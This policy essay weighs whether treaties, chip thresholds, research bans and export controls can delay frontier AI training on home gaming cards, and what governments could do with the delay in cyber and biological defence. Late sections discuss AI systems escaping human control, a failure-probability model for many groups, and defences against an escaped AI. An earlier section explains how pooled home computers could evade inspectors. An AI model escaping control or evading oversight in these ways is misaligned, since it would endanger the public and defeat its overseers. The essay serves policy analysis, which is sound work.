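A ban on releasing model weights would need China to take part, because the strongest model for a 32 GB card comes from Alibaba. If only American companies stopped releasing weights, home users would hardly notice. In the US, a ban might conflict with the constitutional protection of free speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections.

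A government also cannot take back a model that is already public. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. Export controls therefore have to act at the right chokepoints, such as chip factories, rather than on a file stored on thousands of hard drives. The treaty's limit on further training is meant for published models, but 16 H100s could reach it in ten weeks without any inspector watching. For clusters smaller than that, the limit would depend mostly on people obeying the law.

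### Thresholds that have to keep falling

As long as home training is years away, every frontier run needs a data centre that inspectors can find. Better methods gradually make inspection less effective. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, so the largest cluster that can safely go unmonitored shrinks at the same rate. If the right limit today is 16 H100s, in about four years it would be a single RTX 5090. They doubt that governments could monitor home computers then, and think it would be wrong to try.

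Governments might control gaming cards at the factory instead. One company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and only ASML makes the machines needed to print them. But the draft suggests starting with the high-bandwidth memory in data-centre chips, which gaming cards don't use. A register of new gaming cards would also miss the ones already in people's homes.

Fogelson and colleagues note that if frontier abilities spread widely, regulators would need either the cooperation of many people or rules enforced by hardware, which would take new technology and political will. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that secure hardware controls for AI chips would take two to five years to develop. If home training were only four years away, work on these controls would have to start almost immediately, and most people would still own older cards without them.

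### Tens of thousands of possible developers

Byrnes thinks these controls would fail as soon as the new method was known and developed. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he expects that tens of thousands of actors around the world could then train superintelligence from scratch. He writes that knowing where all the giant data centres were and what code they were running would help governments only marginally. He expects researchers to use about ten H100s, which would be "all-but-impossible to track or govern".

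The treaty's numbers support him. Ten H100s are below its limit for unmonitored chips. A training run of 2 × 10²² FLOP would need approval, but a group that didn't ask could finish it on those chips in less than a month, and inspectors would have no obvious reason to visit. Lowering the approval threshold wouldn't help, because inspectors would still have to find the run.

Data-centre controls would still be useful if early versions of the method were inefficient. A training run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take ten H100s about 3,200 years, so only the largest sites could train the first human-level system, and inspectors could stop them. The controls would then weaken over years as the method improved. This gradual decline seems more likely than sudden failure, but a treaty that relies on it would provide no protection if Byrnes were right.

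### The case for restricting research

Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "controversial and normally a bad idea" but think superintelligence can't be prevented without them. Steady progress in algorithms would keep lowering the safe limit on chips, and a single invention could bring years of progress at once, with little warning. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, and they think people's ability to learn from little data suggests that much better algorithms exist. They also expect approaches other than deep learning to need far less computation, and admit that the treaty would fail if one of these succeeded.

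The treaty would therefore restrict research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as work on decentralised training and better AI chips. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted. The coalition could extend the restrictions to brain-inspired AI, connectomics (mapping the brain's wiring) and consumer hardware that is good at training AI.

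Only this measure slows the improvement of methods, so only this one postpones home training itself. If gaming cards stopped improving and methods improved 1.6-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold, it would be about 25 years, instead of ten, before a gaming card could match today's frontier training.

There are precedents for controlling dangerous knowledge and research. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making nuclear weapons is secret in the US from the moment anyone produces it, even a private citizen. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from publishing the principle of the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether the law was constitutional. Biologists meeting at Asilomar in 1975 voluntarily agreed not to do some dangerous genetic experiments. From 1994, an international centre paid former Soviet weapons scientists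 to do peaceful work. Scher and colleagues caution that precedents show only that a measure is feasible, and four countries have acquired nuclear weapons despite the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Byrnes thinks controls can't reach the research that matters, because he expects the new method to come through the work of people who experiment with toy models and publish their papers and code online. He considers government regulation of this work so unlikely that it's "a waste of time to even talk about it". He adds that US export restrictions on an algorithm failed to stop its spread and were later ruled unconstitutional. He probably means the rules on cryptography, which Scher and colleagues list among their precedents because the US used them to hold back private work until 1996.

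Monitoring researchers would work better if few people could make the discovery. The leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical, so Scher and colleagues think governments could track many of them through interviews, employment checks and whistleblowers. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions know the basics of the field. If the breakthrough comes from experiments with toy models, as Byrnes expects, nobody may be monitoring the people who make it.

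A research ban could still slow these people down. Scher and colleagues would first restrict funding and publication, because most researchers want legal, paid work. Researchers haven't found the brain's learning algorithm after decades of work with open journals, grants and shared code, so the search would presumably take longer without those. But the ban would have to start while the research still looked harmless. Once somebody had published a method that works on a gaming card, a ban could only slow further improvements.

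A ban on language models alone could make matters worse. Byrnes complains that researchers who want to replace language models with something more powerful already present their work as the safer option, and that campaigns against language models help them do so. Scher and colleagues define AI broadly because they have a similar worry. But a broad definition has more drawbacks. Limits on connectomics could hold back medical research on the brain. Under the treaty as a whole, countries would also give up useful AI, the US would lose its lead, foreign inspectors would see some secrets, and governments would gain powers they could abuse. Scher and colleagues accept these drawbacks because they think superintelligence could kill everyone. Someone who considers that very unlikely would have little reason to accept them.

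### Pooling home computers

People who can't train a model on one card might combine many. Under the treaty, chips that work together on one task count as a single cluster even if they are in different homes, so an undeclared pool of more than 40 RTX 5090s would be illegal. How many cards a pool needs depends on the method:

| Training run | FLOP | RTX 5090s needed to finish in a year |
|---|---|---|
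| Byrnes's estimate for human-level AI | 2 × 10²² | 8 |
| A human lifetime's computation, middle estimate | 10²⁴ | 380 |
| Usual upper limit for Anthropic's frontier models | 10²⁶ | 38,000 |

These numbers assume that the cards lose no time waiting for each other, which is optimistic over home internet connections. A card with 32 GB of memory can train a model of about 2 billion parameters by the standard method. Each time the computers combine what they have learned, they would have to exchange about 4 GB, which takes over five minutes at an upload speed of 100 megabits per second. Chips in a data centre make the same kind of exchange every few seconds.

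The computers could each work alone for an hour between exchanges, but their copies of the model would diverge and learn less from the same computation. A larger model would be even harder to train, because the computers would have to split it between them and exchange data at every step. Better decentralised methods could reduce these losses, which is why the treaty would restrict research on them.

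A pool would be much harder to spot than a data centre. Even 38,000 cards would draw only about 22 megawatts, spread over thousands of homes that each used no more power than a keen gamer's. With hourly exchanges, each home would upload nearly 100 GB a day, about as much as a continuous live video broadcast. An internet provider could see the traffic but couldn't easily tell it from a large backup if it were encrypted.

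Recruitment would probably expose a large pool. If training takes 10²⁶ FLOP, tens of thousands of people would need the software and a way to find each other, and one informant would be enough to expose them. Criminals could instead hijack other people's computers, though the owners might notice the noise and the electricity bill. Pooling is therefore a minor threat to central control at that scale. It is barely necessary at 2 × 10²² FLOP, because the eight cards needed could belong to one household or a few friends. Pooling matters most at around 10²⁴ FLOP, where a few hundred committed people might finish a run in a year or two without anyone noticing.

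### Which situation the measures of 2026 fit

The main American measures cover models that run on their developers' servers. Under White House guidelines completed in August, companies voluntarily submit closed models with the strongest hacking abilities for government testing before release. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reports that the guidelines exempt open-weight models from American companies. At the current lag, an ability tested for in a closed model could reach home computers about a year later in an untested open model. That weakens the case for the exemption, which would make sense if open models always stayed too weak to be dangerous.

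A House bill from July would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). A company can switch off a model on its own servers, but nobody can switch off every downloaded copy. Senate negotiators are also working on a bill that would let the government block unsafe models (Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). If that power covered open weights before their release, it could put home users further behind data centres, at least for American models. More than 20 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, have urged policymakers not to restrict open-weight models broadly (Miller (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft urge US to avoid broad restrictions on open AI models*).

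By mid-October the US had not banned Chinese open-weight models either. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) describes procurement bans, support for American competitors and technical defences against distillation. Anthropic, for example, now stops users from editing a conversation's history, which makes it harder to extract the model's reasoning. Such defences are useful while home users depend on copies of models trained in data centres, but they would do nothing against a method for training a model from scratch on a gaming card.

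The EU also concentrates on companies. Since 2 August the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its evaluation unit has 36 staff (Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). That might be enough to supervise a few dozen companies, but not tens of thousands of people training models at home.

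The EU's rules could adapt better than the American ones if home training were some years away, because the Commission can lower its threshold or designate a model based on its capabilities. For now, the pressure is probably to raise the threshold, which would let staff concentrate on the strongest models. Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026) that tens of models would soon pass the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, which dates from 2023, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it. But if a brain-like method needed only 10²⁴ FLOP, the current threshold would already be ten times too high.

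## What a delay of months or years would allow governments and defenders to do

Most controls on AI can only delay the spread of a dangerous ability, so their value depends on what people do with the extra time. *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, by the policy researcher Helen Toner, calls this time an adaptation buffer. While only a few companies have an ability, everyone else can prepare for criminals and terrorists to have it too.

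Toner was replying to a proposal to keep such abilities from terrorists indefinitely by tracking chips, guarding model weights and building safeguards into models. She agrees that attacks could be catastrophic but doesn't think these measures would prevent them for long. To stop novices from engineering smallpox, a government has to control access to a fixed level of ability, and that level gets cheaper to reach every year. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon takes less and less uranium. Inspectors would start with enrichment plants and end up investigating anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

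### Lengthening the buffer and using it

In Toner's account, the buffer starts before anyone has the ability, as soon as somebody can clearly see it coming:

buffer = date the ability becomes widely available − date somebody clearly foresees it

Suppose AI on home computers gains an ability a year after frontier models do. If developers foresee the ability six months before it appears at the frontier, defenders have 18 months to prepare. If a developer takes four months to notice what its new model can do and tell anyone, defenders have eight months. Toner therefore supports short delays in releasing weights and better forecasting, such as trials that measure how much a model helps people make biological weapons. OpenAI had already warned that its models were "on the cusp" of helping novices create known biological threats, so Toner considered the time to prepare for that ability to have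 begun.

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) describe what people can do with the time. They assume that an ability exists and that some people will misuse it, and look for ways to make the misuse harder, less successful or less damaging. For example, a criminal might use AI to write emails that trick an arms manufacturer's staff into giving away secret files. The company could make its employees' contact details harder to find, train them to recognise such emails, and let very few of them open the most sensitive files. It could also plant false documents among the real ones, so that a thief couldn't trust what he had stolen. These defences work equally well whether the criminal's model runs in a data centre or on a gaming card.

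Pilz and colleagues advise governments to require the largest developers, who usually reach a dangerous ability first, to test for it and share the results. Governments could then pay the same companies to build defences with their stronger models, and tighten controls on the physical things an attacker needs, such as laboratory equipment. Meanwhile, developers would give their weights only to responsible researchers. Some defences would need new legal permissions, because a program that protects a power company's network needs access to it, and detecting AI-written manipulation might mean reading private messages. Pilz and colleagues also want governments to have restrictions ready, possibly including a moratorium on some kinds of research, in case an ability favours attackers so strongly that no acceptable defence would work.

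### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Cybersecurity ought to be a good use of the delay, because once a programmer has fixed a flaw, everyone can install the fix. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave companies and open-source developers access to its Mythos model to find flaws in important software. Anthropic also used its models to look for flaws in open-source software, and it publishes the results.

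| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to developers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |

The May figures are from Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and the November figures are from Anthropic (2026). Between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and developers patched about three. At that rate, developers would need nearly four years to patch the remaining 4,458, even if Anthropic reported no more. This estimate is rough because many reports were recent and some flaws may not be worth fixing. It also excludes any flaws that large companies fixed in their own products.

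Developers have published patches for 629 findings, according to Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026), which is a low share of the 5,087 that Anthropic has reported. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) describes the project as a failure and gives a much lower rate of 217 fixes for 37,966 findings. But Cornelißen points out that the 217 are only the entries that Anthropic's ledger marks as "fixed". Anthropic also hasn't reported most of the 37,966 to anyone yet, so nobody could have fixed those.

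The speed at which software flaws get fixed is limited by human labour. Anthropic's *Glasswing initial update* says that finding flaws has become much easier, but that people still have to check them, report them and write the patches. In October the company began offering to send reports without checking them first, and projects that accepted received nearly 5,000. Their developers, many of them volunteers, then have to do the checking. According to VulnCheck, the developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 such reports, confirmed six as minor flaws and had nine still to assess. Cornelißen runs a much smaller search in which every finding is checked before it is reported. Developers have fixed 80% of its 120 findings, which suggests that checking first is worthwhile but hard to do on a large scale.

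A patch also protects only the people who install it. In March 2017 Microsoft fixed a flaw in Windows, and two months later the WannaCry worm used it to disable computers in British hospitals that hadn't installed the update. Even state-sponsored hackers often get in through flaws for which a patch already exists, according to the 2026 annual report of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), as reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

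### What attackers did with cheap models

In June, the intelligence alliance of the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that AI would transform hacking within months. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the new Chinese model was well below the latest frontier models. Uren's claim in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026) that it was already too late to keep AI hacking abilities from attackers was therefore premature for the strongest ones.

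In September, software makers were issuing patches at a record rate, but officials hadn't seen a similar rise in attacks. Two months later, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had seen one, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The agency attributed attackers' lower costs largely to ready-made hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models" or illegally resold access to closed ones.

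The rise began about five months after Glasswing, but attackers had not necessarily caught up with Mythos by then. The NCSC says they used no new weaknesses, and their tools let them do nothing a typical attacker couldn't already do. AI made familiar attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. The agency thinks standard security practice would have prevented nearly all of them, so many victims had already had years to prepare. More time helps only if something also makes organisations act, such as a law that holds them or their software suppliers responsible for the damage.

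VulnCheck found that attackers had used only two of 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, and takes this as a sign that the company exaggerated the danger. But attackers may have ignored the rest because older flaws still worked, or because developers had fixed the new ones in time.

### Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more

Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, explains why Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, expects AI to help attackers more for now. An attacker can easily tell whether a break-in worked, so an AI agent can keep trying until it succeeds. Defenders rarely get such a clear signal, and they work on systems that people are using. A bad patch can shut down a company as effectively as an attack, so a human has to approve each risky change. In its annual report, the NCSC is more optimistic about the long run, because defenders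 own their systems and can redesign them, but it warns that this will take investment. Both views can be right, and together they make a good case for a delay, which would cover the period when attackers have the advantage.

The threat also keeps changing. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports the institute's February 2026 estimate that the length of hacking tasks AI could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, task length would grow about two and a half times in six months, roughly the time open-weight models take to catch up. Defenders with access to the newest model would therefore have a considerable advantage over attackers using open ones, but they would have to start preparing for more capable attacks before they had finished preparing for the current ones.

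More capable models may be much harder to defend against. In April, Mythos became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that by December, two OpenAI models with their safeguards turned off had broken into a better-protected network in every completed run, although the testers hadn't deliberately left a way in. If open-weight models stay about as far behind as they are now, one could match this in the first half of 2027, and good basic security might then not be enough.

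### Why biology needs an earlier start

Biological defences take longer because somebody has to manufacture and distribute them. Scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain approved the first fully tested vaccine that December. This was the fastest vaccine development in history, and it built on years of research into similar viruses. It still took until late 2021 for half the world's population to get a first dose. Even at that speed, a vaccine begun after an attack would come too late for many people.

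Defenders also can't count on advance warning of an attack. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* points out that no company can monitor a model running on local hardware for signs of weapons work. The model's own refusals offer little protection either. The non-profit SaferAI found that GLM 5.2 refused none of the hacking or risky biology tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

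An attacker with a home model would still need materials and a laboratory. Toner suggests that companies that make DNA to order check what their customers are asking for, as do Pilz and colleagues. Toner also suggests stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring for outbreaks and developing drugs that work against many viruses. None of these measures requires knowing which virus an attacker will choose, so governments can start before home models can help with an attack. The measures might still fail. Pilz and colleagues think biotechnology may greatly favour attackers, and one dangerous DNA order that a company misses could do far more harm than one hacked company.

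### Six months, two years and five years

Past emergencies, laws and treaties give an idea of what would fit into each delay:

| Precedent | Time taken | 6 months | 2 years | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain's emergency COVID-19 law, from introduction to approval | 6 days | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Usual period for keeping a new software flaw private | 90 days | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| COVID-19 vaccine, from genome to first full approval | 11 months | No | Yes | Yes |
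| First dose for half the world, from genome | About 22 months | No | Barely | Yes |
| EU AI Act, from proposal to becoming law | 3 years 3 months | No | No | Yes |
| Ozone treaty, from discovery of the ozone hole to taking effect | Over 3½ years | No | No | Yes |
| EU AI Act, from proposal to enforcement against general-purpose models | 5 years 3 months | No | No | Not quite |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, from UN resolution to taking effect | Over 8 years | No | No | No |

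Six months is enough for urgent patches and emergency laws, and for buying equipment that factories already make, but not for replacing the old systems that many hospitals and power companies depend on. AI on home computers is currently nine months to a little over a year behind the frontier. The fastest vaccine took about that long to develop, so a delay of that length would leave no time to distribute one.

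If home training became possible two years after a breakthrough, the low end of the estimated wait, a country would have time to produce a vaccine against a particular threat and clear much of its backlog of software flaws. A new regulator or treaty would probably come too late unless somebody had already drafted it. Five years would be enough to pass most national laws, build new vaccine factories, develop better-designed software and perhaps agree on a narrow treaty. In several of the table's precedents the danger was already obvious, so governments preparing for an attack that hasn't happened would probably be slower.

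A treaty can be useful even if some countries break it. The Soviet Union violated the Biological Weapons Convention on a large scale. But *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* notes that only Syria has recently claimed to have biological weapons, and that scientists couldn't admit to working on them. A ban on dangerous uses of AI might discourage people in the same way after the hardware has spread, though it would hardly deter a terrorist.

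### If one uncontrolled system is enough

Toner's argument is about people misusing AI. She says it doesn't cover AI systems that escape human control, because people have no experience of adapting to machines smarter than themselves. Loss of control is the danger that worries Byrnes most, and it changes how useful a delay would be.

Suppose *n* groups run a dangerous AI, and each has a chance *p* of losing control of it disastrously in any given year. If the groups are independent, then:

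chance of a year without disaster = (1 − p)ⁿ

If *p* were 0.1%, to take an example, ten companies would have a 99% chance of getting through the year safely. With 10,000 groups, closer to the number Byrnes expects, the chance would be about 1 in 22,000. Even if better safety methods made each group 100 times less likely to fail, the 10,000 groups would have only a 90% chance of a safe year and a 37% chance of a safe decade. A delay keeps *n* small for a while but does not affect what happens afterwards.

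A delay improves the odds permanently only if someone uses it to build lasting protections. Researchers might find a method of controlling such an AI that is reliable and cheap enough that almost everyone uses it. Governments might set up controls that keep *n* small indefinitely, though this gets harder as the necessary hardware shrinks. Or defences might become good enough to contain an escaped AI, so that one failure would no longer mean disaster.

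Pilz and colleagues see several difficulties. If a company shelves a new model because it is uncontrollable, falling costs will still let others build a similar one. If the leading companies spend their time on safety, less careful rivals may catch up. The leading companies could agree to pause together, but this works only while few others can build such models. And if advanced models are hard to control, defenders can't safely use them.

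But many defences would work against both dangers. An escaped AI might also need to break into computers or order DNA, so better security and screening would hinder it. If companies had millions of reliable AI systems working in data centres, an escaped one running on a gaming card would be vastly outnumbered. The main disagreement is whether it could still cause a catastrophe before they stopped it. If it could, progress in research on control would matter more than the length of the delay.

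### The objection that central control concentrates power

Delaying wide access to AI leaves the strongest systems with a few companies and governments, which might abuse them or refuse to give up their advantage. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* argues that intrusive measures need stronger justification, particularly if they cause problems for democratic accountability. It notes that stopping the spread of nuclear weapons has taken decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, though inspectors could focus on enriched uranium. Controls on home training would have to focus on graphics cards that millions of people already own.

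Wide access also has benefits. Bernardi and colleagues write that open models encourage innovation, spread decision-making power and let outsiders examine how the models behave. They add that people have already used open models to make sexual images of real people without their consent. They would rather reduce such harms through adaptation where possible, because restricting a model also stops people from using it for good purposes. For example, removing a model's knowledge of viruses to stop it from helping terrorists would also stop it from helping medical students learn about them.

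Supporters of central control can reply that wide access wouldn't make power equal, since a company could run millions of copies of a model while a home user runs one. Inspecting the company's data centres could limit that power without searching private homes. But once frontier AI no longer needs data centres, central control means monitoring ordinary people. The danger of misuse alone probably wouldn't justify that monitoring, since defences can reduce the danger, but someone convinced that a single uncontrolled AI could kill everyone might still think the monitoring justified.

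The buffer also gives an advantage to whoever gets the new model first. Anthropic decided who that was for Glasswing, and organisations outside the programme had to wait. A government could make this fairer by publishing the rules for early access and reserving places for hospitals, small utilities and volunteer developers. It could also set an end date for each delay, so that officials would have to justify any extension in public.
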